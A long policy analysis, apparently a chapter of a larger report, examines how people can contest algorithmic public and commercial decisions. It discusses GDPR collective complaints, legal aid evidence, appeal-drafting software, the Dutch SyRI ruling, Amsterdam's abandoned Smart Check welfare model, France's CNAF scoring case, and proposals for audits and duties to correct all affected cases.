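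In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade when she found that her name had disappeared from the list, and staff told her to reapply. Another, an immigrant from El Salvador, had not wanted to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country. Her case manager helped her appeal and she won, but she still did not understand why the authority had refused her. She said she would not do it again: "I don't wanna bother anybody." She appealed because somebody she trusted did much of the work, and a better explanation would probably have made little difference.

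People with more money and education also want others with them when they object. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Nine had a property in the Netherlands and the rest elsewhere, mostly in Spain. They discussed a system that Amsterdam had designed to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals with a random forest, a machine learning method. The city had not put it into use by January 2024, so the participants reacted to an invented letter that accused them of illegal letting and threatened a fine of up to €21,750.

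Participants also received an information sheet that explained the result in numbers. For example, the street code had added 3.87 to the risk, and the report's anonymity had added 2.5. One participant answered, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants wanted to know which rule they had broken and what evidence the city had. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), gives a fuller account and adds that some began to question the software only when they imagined that it had flagged them by mistake. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not want to know how it worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Many wanted help from an independent person who understood both the law and the technology, and participants generally thought that they could realistically contest the system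 itself only as a group. The participants were home owners reacting to an imaginary fine, and they had far better means of objecting than Teresa.

Some people who receive an unexplained refusal turn to strangers online. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and analysed the roughly 5% that clearly concerned visitor visas. Canada's software sorts these applications and can approve a person's eligibility, but only officers can refuse. One man wrote that an officer had refused him a transit visa for insufficient funds, though he had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Posters mostly tried to work out what the officer had wanted to see rather than dispute the refusal, and others advised them to show property or a letter from an employer. That may help the next application, but it doesn't alert the department that the last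 refusal was questionable.

### Complaints on behalf of many people

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets anyone authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows this. The French Uber drivers relied on an organisation in much this way. This arrangement spares people the legal work, but they still have to know that something happened and ask for help.

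The second paragraph is more useful to people who never object, because it allows each country to let such organisations complain and sue without anybody's authorisation, though not claim compensation. Only a few countries have used this option fully. Elsewhere, an organisation that suspects a welfare office of making unlawful decisions must first find someone the office has harmed who is willing to put their name to a complaint. If the complaint succeeds, the ruling may cover only that person, as it did when the Austrian regulator stopped the credit agency KSV1870 from using one complainant's data for automated decisions.

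In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the option broadly. Germany's federation of consumer organisations had sued Facebook's parent company under national consumer law over how it informed users about data sharing in online games. The Court held that the federation did not have to identify individual users or show that the company had infringed any particular person's rights. It only had to show that the practice could affect the rights of identifiable people.

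The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations seek court orders on behalf of consumers against traders who break certain EU laws, including the GDPR and now the AI Act. They can do this without individual consumers' authorisation and without proving that any consumer lost money. They can also claim compensation, but each country decides whether consumers have to join the case or are included unless they leave it. In cross-border cases, the organisation must be a non-profit with at least a year's record of protecting consumers, a condition meant to keep out businesses that sue for profit.

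Marek, the loan applicant with another man's unpaid bill in his file, could benefit from this directive. It doesn't cover Teresa, because her city is not a trader when it decides about rent support. It also excludes a courier blocked by an app, who is a worker rather than a consumer, and asylum seekers. So the strongest collective procedure in EU law covers credit and private insurance but not welfare or migration, where people are often more afraid to complain in their own names.

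*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 challenges to AI systems, some by individuals and others by groups. Public-interest groups could act where harm was spread over many people or hard to trace to one person. They coordinated related cases and kept up pressure through regulators and the media. Organisations responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, withholding information, or making a small concession to end the matter. Wins could be hard to enforce. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with no assets in the EU, ignored fines under the GDPR. The cases were selected for being well documented and high-impact, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often collective challenges succeed.

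The 2020 British protests against an algorithm that set school-leaving grades show what makes collective action easy. The students received their results on the same day, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and knew hundreds of others who were affected. The government withdrew the grades for everybody. People who lose home care or rent support, by contrast, receive their letters separately and seldom know one another. Karusala and colleagues spoke to a Boston lawyer who was preparing a case against landlords' use of a tenant screening algorithm. The lawyer had to find plaintiffs through housing organisations, which meant also helping them with their own refusals.

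Letting organisations act without authorisation would help most with the fourth and sixth conditions, because no affected person has to object in time and the result can cover everyone. It would not replace notice, since somebody has to tell the organisation about the problem. It also costs money that small organisations don't have, and organisations may choose cases that suit a campaign over those that matter most to the people affected.

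### Advocates and legal aid

In Boston, case managers and lawyers made it possible for clients to object by asking for extensions, explaining letters and rehearsing hearings with them. A tenant might tell the hearing officer that she was sorry and it wouldn't happen again, while her lawyer would explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor was reviewing her medication. The lawyer's explanation could give the authority a legal reason to let her stay.

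A randomised trial is the strongest research design for testing whether such help changes results. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied 207 people who had asked a Harvard student law clinic for help with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts, and randomly chose who was offered representation. The offer had no statistically significant effect on the chance of winning, according to a summary by the research library Legal Aid Research, and it delayed the decisions.

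This result surprised many lawyers, but it does not show that representation is useless. People without an offer could find a lawyer elsewhere, and some did. At the hearings, a judge examined each case afresh and could question both sides, so a claimant without a lawyer may still have had a fair chance. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* cautions against generalising too far in either direction. Above all, everyone in the trial had already looked for help with an appeal, so it could not measure what an advocate does for the woman from El Salvador, who would not have appealed at all.

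Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand studied a much larger programme in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*. Applicants for US disability benefits who hire a representative may differ from those who don't, for example because representatives prefer strong cases. To account for this, the economists used differences in how active disability law firms were across places and periods. Having a representative from the start raised the chance of an award at the first decision by 23 percentage points and made appeals less common, but it had no detectable effect on the share of people who eventually received benefits. Representatives apparently brought forward awards that people would otherwise have won on appeal.

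An earlier award matters a lot to someone with no income. The first step of an appeal adds about eight months, according to the Empire Justice Center, and a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make that step optional. But these results describe people whose decision to hire a representative depended on how many law firms were nearby. If they would otherwise have appealed successfully, they were not among the people who give up after the first refusal. So neither study shows how many wrong decisions would be found if advocates approached people who had not asked for help.

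Representation is expensive. Representatives in US disability cases earned $1.2 billion in fees in 2019, according to NBER's *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims*. Most are paid out of the back payments their clients win, so disputes that produce no lump sum, such as Legal Aid's home care cases in Arkansas, depend on public or charitable money. Advocates also need the agency to function well. DREDF, a US disability rights organisation, interviewed 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. They said new rules and procedures at the Social Security Administration had created significant barriers for claimants and their representatives.

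How advocates find their clients may matter as much as how many advocates there are. The NGO workers near Chennai came from Irula communities and went door to door recording which documents each family lacked. In Boston, the refusal letters included information about legal services, but many people did not use it. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a decision system could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them, and let them name a case manager who also receives their letters. If Teresa had ticked such a box when she applied, an adviser would have received the refusal while she was in hospital. This would help with the first, third and fourth conditions. It would add a modest cost per letter, and someone would still have to pay the advisers.

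### Keeping the benefit until the review

An appeal that takes three months is of limited use to someone who cannot pay this month's rent. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court addressed this problem by requiring New York City to hold a hearing before it ended welfare payments. Until then, a caseworker had given seven days' notice, and the recipient could object only in writing before the payments stopped. The five-to-three majority reasoned that a person entitled to the money could otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits." It added that someone who has to look for food every day is in a poor position to argue with a welfare office.

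Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would keep paying people who had no right to the money and were too poor to repay it. He also predicted that agencies would approve new applicants more slowly if removing them became harder. The majority accepted that the state probably could not recover the payments but thought it could limit the loss by holding hearings quickly.

How much an agency loses by continuing to pay people while it reviews their objections depends on how long the review takes. Suppose an agency decides to stop a benefit of €800 a month for 100 people who then object, and 40 of them turn out to be right. If it keeps paying everyone during a two-month review, it loses €96,000 to the other 60. If it stops paying everyone, the 40 go without €64,000 until it refunds them. Stopping costs less in this example, but a refund doesn't undo an eviction. If the review takes one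 week, the agency loses only about €11,000 by continuing to pay. Continued payment therefore gives the agency a reason to hurry, whereas an agency that has already stopped paying saves money by being slow.

The rule also changes who objects. When payments continue during an appeal, people with hopeless cases have a reason to appeal too, which lengthens the queue for everyone. Governments can discourage this by demanding repayment from those who lose. US Medicaid rules let recipients keep their care if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect, usually within about ten days, but allow the state to recover the cost afterwards. Recipients who aren't sure of winning then risk a debt, and those who are cautious or frightened may accept the cut.

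People who challenge a cut to a Scottish disability benefit can receive short-term assistance that makes up the difference until the challenge ends, and they do not have to repay it if they lose. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, rates appeal procedures from 0 to 3 on a scale that favors this approach. A procedure scores 1 if it leaves the burden and the costs to the recipient, 2 if it is effective and suspends the sanction during review, and 3 only if the state also bears the cost of errors.

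No trial has compared these arrangements, so the case for suspension rests mainly on the reasoning in Goldberg. Suspension mostly helps meet the fourth condition, by making a late correction less damaging. It protects only people who already receive something. Teresa was applying for the first time, so there was no payment to continue, and paying every refused applicant until a review would cost far more. Agencies can also fail to apply it, as Arkansas did when it cut off people who had appealed in time and should have kept their care. Where suspension requires an objection, people who miss the ten-day deadline lose the benefit anyway.

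### Making the decision-maker prove its case

When neither side can show whether a decision was right, whoever has the burden of proof loses. In State v. Loomis (2016), Loomis challenged a court's use of COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. As Stewart recounts, Wisconsin's Supreme Court recognised the tool's secrecy as a problem but allowed its use because Loomis could not verify his score without evidence that only the company had.

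Stewart contrasts this with a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants under a fixed rule. The US agency that enforces equal employment law could show the pattern by examining results across many applicants, while a single applicant would have seen only one rejection and could have proved nothing. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

European equality law gives people some help by shifting the burden of proof. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the Court of Justice considered a Danish company's pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women in a reasonably large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. EU directives later extended this approach to race, disability and age at work. Claimants still need facts that suggest discrimination, which refused applicants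 rarely have. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure and presume fault in some cases, but in February 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

Placing the burden of proof on the decision-maker is most attractive when it can obtain the evidence more easily than the person affected, as Australia's welfare department could before Robodebt. Freiesleben and colleagues assume in their work on evidence that a person can appeal to standards the decision-maker has accepted, which they acknowledge is the ideal situation. A department that gains money from each unproven debt has less incentive to accept such evidence, so the law has to settle who loses when there is no evidence.

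Several participants in the Dutch study thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that the city should contact the owner before issuing any warning, explain why the software had flagged the address, and discuss whether the flag was a mistake. This would be more work for the city, but a phone call costs less than an investigation and an appeal.

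The agency cannot always get the facts itself. A welfare office does not know about a claimant's cash income, and requiring it to prove every detail would make fraud easy. A reasonable compromise is for claimants to disclose what only they know and for the agency to prove what it can look up. Where nobody has evidence, who bears the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. Daniel, the 17-year-old without papers, cannot prove his age, and the Home Office cannot disprove it. British policy already requires two officers to conclude that he is clearly an adult before the Home Office treats him as one. But if their impression counts as proof, the burden on the Home Office is light, so the standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it.

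This proposal mainly helps meet the third condition, because people need less information to win, and it gives reviewers a reason to examine the software's evidence. It usually helps only after someone has objected. One exception is a rule that a failure to respond can't count as evidence against someone. The Australian and Michigan systems both treated a missing response as grounds for a debt, so this rule would have protected people who never opened the letter.

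### Software that drafts the appeal

A patient can now upload a refusal letter and her medical records and receive a draft appeal within minutes. Several companies and nonprofits offer such tools for US health insurance, and general chatbots can do much of this too. The tools look up the insurer's criteria, match them to the records, cite medical studies and put the argument in the expected form. They can also translate the letter or explain it in plain language, which may help more people than the draft.

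Language models already draft requests for insurance approval well. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. The models wrote initial requests, not appeals. They averaged above 97%, and the evaluation detected no invented clinical facts. The letters were weaker on administrative content, for which the models needed data from other systems. The test did not measure whether an insurer would have approved the requests.

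Most of the evidence on appeal outcomes comes from what the companies that provide the tools say about their own users. An advertised success rate of 80% would only match the rate at which Medicare Advantage insurers reversed the refusals that people appealed in 2024. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients whom insurers have refused and count how many in each half eventually received the care, including those who never appealed.

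The number of appeals matters more than the quality of the letters. If drafting tools doubled the 2024 rate of 115 appeals per 1,000 refusals and only half of the added appeals succeeded, about 57 more people per 1,000 refusals would get at least part of what their doctors requested. The tools cost little per letter, so even a much smaller effect would justify them. They could help a great deal with the fourth condition, and somewhat with the third, for people who have a phone, their records and the energy to start.

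A poor draft can also do damage. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which compiled coverage rules for training and testing such software, warns that careless letter generators harm the most vulnerable people, because accuracy matters most in desperate cases. A British claimant could lose an existing award if a tool encouraged her to ask for a reconsideration without mentioning that risk, whereas a human adviser might have advised her not to ask.

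Insurers and agencies will adapt to a rise in appeals. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals and receives 1,150 appeals. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 380 hours. If drafting tools raised the number to 5,000, it would take almost 1,700 hours. The insurer could hire more reviewers, or it could refuse less, which would be the best result for patients. It could also let software summarise the appeals and draft the refusals, leaving a doctor two minutes to sign each one. Polished letters that all sound alike would make this more tempting and make the one unusual fact in a patient's letter easier to miss.

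The same technology could help honest reviewers. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* suggests a model that predicts whether an appeal deserves to succeed, so that regulators can deal with wrongful refusals sooner and audit insurers' reviews. But an insurer could use such a model to reject, unread, the appeals it predicts should fail. Diakopoulos (2026) maintains in *Arguing with AI* that a challenge is an argument about facts and norms that an AI system should not referee itself. A practical rule would let software approve an appeal by itself but not refuse one, and would require the reviewer to respond to the specific facts the person raised. Public agencies might instead try to limit the number of requests they handle. The proposed EU amendment that would let organisations refuse abusive requests for data could look attractive to an office that receives thousands of machine-written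 ones.

### People outside all five

All of these measures could fail to help a man of 40 who has just lost his job, his flat and his postal address. He applies for housing support, but a faulty program refuses him and the letter goes to his old address. In some countries an organisation could complain without his authorisation, but nobody has told it about the fault. Legal aid advisers don't know that he exists. He wasn't receiving the support before, so there is no payment to continue. The city would have to prove its case only if he disputed the decision. Software could draft his appeal, but it needs the letter, which he has never seen.

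Some people know about a decision and have good reason not to object. A migrant who fears that one office will pass her address to another will not feel safer because the appeal is easier to write. A better appeal form doesn't help people who cannot object for themselves and have no guardian or advocate, or a borrower who sees nothing to appeal because she has just been approved for a loan she can't repay. Review can also come too late. A patient sent home too early may fall on the first night, before even a two-day appeal could be decided.

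## Proposals that do not depend on an objection

A person whose refusal letter goes to an old address will not ask anyone to check the program that refused them. Somebody else has to test the program before the city uses it, or examine its decisions afterwards, without waiting for a complaint. Two Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud show what such checks can achieve. A court stopped SyRI in 2020 without proof that it had treated any particular person wrongly. Amsterdam dropped its own system, Smart Check, in 2023 after unusually thorough testing.

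### How SyRI chose whom to investigate

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let the Dutch government link data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Under legislation from 2014, municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, debts, pensions and benefits. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court said it was hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify.

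A foundation that handled data for the municipalities replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the files through a risk model. Each warning sign added points, and rarer signs added more. One sign was receiving welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for a married couple. If the total passed a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the record and sent it to the labour inspectorate, where analysts removed false alarms and chose the cases worth investigating. The minister then sent the agencies a "risk report" on each of these people and could keep it for up to two years.

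The State described the model as a simple decision tree. The judges assumed that it involved no data mining or deep learning, but they could not check this. The State kept the model and its warning signs secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them.

The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a report about them, but officials did not have to notify them if it did. A report could not by itself justify taking away a benefit, so it worked much like the fraud flag on Teresa's file.

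### Why nobody had to prove an error

Several organisations sued the State in March 2018. They included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups and an association representing psychotherapists and their patients. Two writers joined as individuals, and the trade union federation FNV supported the case. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised SyRI in a brief to the court, according to *Briefly Noted* (2020).

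Dutch law lets interest groups sue to protect general interests, so the organisations did not need to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. They argued that the legislation itself breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges rejected the two writers' claims as inadmissible because neither had shown any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. Few people could have shown this, since the government did not tell people when it processed their data. A national council representing benefit claimants also could not continue as a party because it had no legal personality.

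On 5 February 2020 the judges agreed with the State that welfare fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But an interference with private life must also be proportionate, and they held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to ensure this.

Because the model was secret, a person could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. The judges also could not tell whether SyRI was picking out people for being poor or having a migrant background, which was a real risk because the government had used it only in so-called problem districts. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed the combination of data in advance. Before the GDPR applied, the State had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole,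 but it had not assessed those of each of the five projects.

The court declared the SyRI provisions to have no binding effect but left in place the general rule that allows the agencies to exchange data. It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it held that a report significantly affects the person even if no investigation follows. Teresa's lawyer could cite that holding in a dispute over the fraud flag.

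OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes the ruling as a victory above all for residents of the poor neighbourhoods the government had targeted, most of whom had no part in the case. But the ruling came six years after the legislation took effect, and because it was about the legislation, it did not establish whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

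In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing software to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

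Smart Check used a machine-learning model that lets people see how each factor contributes to a score. The city trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and stand-ins for them such as postcode. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were referred to an investigator.

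The training data were a weak point because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the model could learn any prejudice in their choices. The city also admitted that its label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. After the council first met the project team in autumn 2021, the city cut the number of variables and excluded age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. The city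 went ahead, and elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

### What the tests found

Amsterdam had to choose what "fair" meant. The figures for its first model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show why this was difficult. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 35, including 14 who had done nothing that warranted investigation. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 53, including 18 wrongly.

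Innocent non-Dutch applicants had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for innocent Dutch applicants. Among flagged applicants, however, 40% of the Dutch were innocent, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people per 100 applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Even exact equality would not have removed the other differences. The figures imply that about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants were innocent, and 53 of every 100 Dutch ones. With 14 wrong flags per 100 applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still face a 35% chance of an investigation, and an innocent Dutch one 26%.

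To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had been found worth investigating, and more weight to non-Western applicants whose applications were in order. It did the reverse for Western nationalities. The table shows which groups were wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

| Screening by | Wrongly flagged more often |
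|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; people with Dutch nationality |
| First model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch people (30% more often than Dutch); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as Western); men (14% more often than women) |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (22% more often than men); people with Dutch nationality |

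Lighthouse Reports ran its own tests and found that the correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

In the pilot, which Lighthouse Reports says ran from June to August 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was hardly better at finding errors. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

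Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is a 22% difference, but a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it had wrongly flagged twice as many of each, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable on the statistics alone.

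Groot Wassink thought he could not defend continuing with an algorithm that had shown bias. The applicants in the pilot also faced real investigations, so applicants would have borne any harm from another year of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected earlier that adjusting the data for nationality would not prevent discrimination against groups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

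Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that dropping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, whose screening the city had also found to be biased. The city learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the software with. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Dropping Smart Check was defensible, but the city should have examined the process that replaced it just as closely.

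### The French benefit scores

A much larger system is before the French courts. CNAF, the national family benefit agency, chooses which households to check using a statistical model fitted to past cases, a method it calls data mining. The model calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Being unemployed, having a low income or receiving disability benefits raises a household's score.

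In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the scoring. They rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and argue in one brief that targeting lone parents discriminates against women. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. The French ombudsman supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court, and the plaintiffs submitted an internal CNAF study from 2025 that they say acknowledges discriminatory effects.

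CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the agency's ethics committee and charter as safeguards. The agency credits targeted checks with good results. Its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports more than €508.8 million in fraud detected in 2025, up from €449.2 million, but that total does not show how much the scores contributed.

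According to notes from November 2025, the agency's own advisers warned that a court might treat a decisive score as an automated decision even if a person takes part, much as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case (CNAF, 2025).

CNAF now fills in some income figures itself, and households can report that a figure is wrong. Households that reported a figure as €150 too high in at least two quarterly declarations were 2.9 times as likely to fall into the model's target group, according to the ethics committee's minutes from the previous month (CNAF, 2025). Such reports are rare and usually mistaken, so the correlation may be real. But if the model uses these reports, a household that correctly disputes a figure becomes more likely to be checked.

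The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has since ruled. France's employment agency has tested a similar targeting algorithm on 7,000 files and could extend it to more than six million people, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026).

### Bans and random checks

The French organisations want the court to ban the scoring altogether. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, offers a possible replacement. It would require the agency to choose households at random, without regard to their family situation, income or benefits, unless it had information suggesting fraud.

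Opponents of a ban can reply that it discards a useful tool. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 households, has overpaid 300 of them, and has enough staff to check 1,000. Random checks would find about 30 of the overpayments. A model that found them at three times that rate would find about 90, so a ban would leave about 60 more undiscovered.

But if lone parents make up a fifth of the households and the model directs half of the checks at them, a lone parent would have a 25% chance of a check and everybody else about 6%, compared with 10% for everyone under random selection. Most of the extra lone parents checked would have done nothing wrong. CNAF itself says that obtaining correct data at the source reduces the risk of overpayment, so the loss from a ban may also shrink over time.

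Random selection has an advantage over returning to human judgment because it removes the caseworker's prejudices as well as the model's bias. Banning the scores alone would leave the caseworker's prejudices in place. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), French police trigger several thousand benefit checks every year just by saying they suspect somebody. The group challenged the underlying data-sharing rules in a separate case in November.

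The case for a ban is strongest where the agency has a fairer way to decide, such as choosing at random whom to check. Random selection cannot determine whether Daniel, the 17-year-old without papers, is a child. An officer has to decide that, and a ban on age-estimation software would leave the officer with only their own judgment.

### Impact assessments before use

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could occur, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the regulator.

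The AI Omnibus postponed both Article 27 and the notice duty to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have until August 2030 for systems already in use.

Popescu Ljungholm wants to extend these assessments to all high-risk commercial uses, because Article 22 lets people react to a decision but does not require organisations to look for discrimination before it starts. She also points out that the AI Act requires tests for bias without specifying which measure of fairness to use. Amsterdam's model could have satisfied one measure and failed another.

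The obvious weakness is that the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment. With SyRI, each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the body that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. Amsterdam took far more care, but its professional advisers still all approved a model that performed badly in the pilot.

Still, an assessment can be useful if outsiders can see it and the organisation commits in advance to the result it must reach. Amsterdam's team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they had a reason to measure it. The city could also have set the largest acceptable gap before the pilot and answered the Participation Council's objections in public. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have agreed, but that is an argument against giving the council a veto, not against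 requiring the city to answer it. The pilot also showed that testing on past cases is not enough. Organisations need to repeat the assessment with real results, but Article 27 requires an update only if the organisation itself considers the assessment out of date.

### Audits and public registers

An independent audit removes the conflict of interest if the auditors have access to the system. Rotterdam had used a risk-scoring algorithm on welfare recipients since 2018, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists obtained information through a records request and tested the model on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The journalists found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and the city suspended the system.

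Amsterdam handed over its code at once. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned totals for each group. This protects applicants' privacy, but the auditors have to trust the city's figures. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation.

Few people can do this work, and most cities have never attempted it. The Amsterdam analysis took eight months. At that pace, one team could examine three systems in two years. A sensible response would be to reserve full audits for systems that affect many people or can take away their income, and to require agencies to publish error rates by group for the rest. An agency can calculate these rates without an auditor if it already records why it flagged people and what investigators found.

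Public registers help auditors and campaigners find systems, but organisations write their own entries. In the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam said Smart Check was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city based both claims on tests done before the pilot, and the pilot contradicted them. Registers should show results from actual use and keep entries for systems that failed, so that other cities can learn from them.

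Agencies often object that fraudsters would exploit anything they disclose. The SyRI judges left room for some secrecy, since they faulted the legislation for offering neither insight into the model nor other legal safeguards to compensate. An independent auditor with full access might therefore partly substitute for publishing every warning sign. CNAF's conduct makes the case for total secrecy harder to accept. La Quadrature du Net notes that CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court five days after publishing a new version on its website.

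### Inspections without complaints

Italy's regulator acted against Foodinho on its own initiative, but the delivery firm was still breaking the same rules three years later. Criticism from a regulator also had limited effect in SyRI's history. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, Dutch agencies compared welfare recipients' water use with their living arrangements in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised this, investigators created a separate "black box" environment, where they kept linking records and developing risk profiles until 2010.

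Inspectors could move faster if they sampled decisions instead of arguing about whether a human was involved. If an error like Teresa's double entry affects one in 100 refusals, an inspector who draws 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected case. At an hour per file, this would take one person about eight weeks. The inspector would have to check the individual entries, because the total of €19,400 looks normal. To find errors that show up only in the applicant's own papers, such as another man's debt in Marek's file, the inspector would have to call the applicant.

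Appeals can still delay a fine for years, but the GDPR also lets a regulator order an organisation to limit or stop its processing. An order to stop automatic refusals until the city fixes the entries would help applicants sooner than a fine would. The city could challenge that order in court too, and a regulator has to be fairly sure before it halts a system that also pays people correctly.

### Correcting everyone affected

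An agency that finds one error is not obliged to look for others. The GDPR requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody asks, but it does not require Teresa's city to reopen old refusals and pay the rent support it owes. A duty to correct all affected cases would make the city, once one error was proven, search for everyone else who had the same payment listed twice, recalculate their income and pay them without an application.

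For a fixed rule this can cost little, because the computer that made the mistake can also list the people it affected. The amount owed grows with delay. If 400 people each lost €250 a month, the city would owe €300,000 after three months and €6 million after five years. The duty would also change an agency's incentives. Australia's welfare department could lose cases at the tribunal and keep what it had taken from everybody else. That would no longer be profitable if each loss exposed all the other debts.

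An agency might avoid the duty by settling cases it could lose or by recording a shared cause as a one-off mistake. The duty should therefore begin when staff discover that errors share a cause, whether through an appeal, a settlement or their own checks. Reviewers should have to record why they overturned a decision, and someone outside the agency would need to read a sample of those records.

The harder objection is that some errors have no clear list of victims. Suppose the Conseil d'État finds that CNAF's scores discriminate against lone parents. Of two mothers the agency checked because of their scores, one may have done nothing wrong and waited two months for her money, while the other had received €2,000 too much. Paying the first for the delay seems right. It is much less clear that the second should keep the €2,000, since anyone else with the same overpayment would have to return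 it if a random check found it. A duty to repay suits the double entry and Australia's income averaging well, but biased selection needs a different remedy, perhaps a fixed payment for an unjustified investigation.

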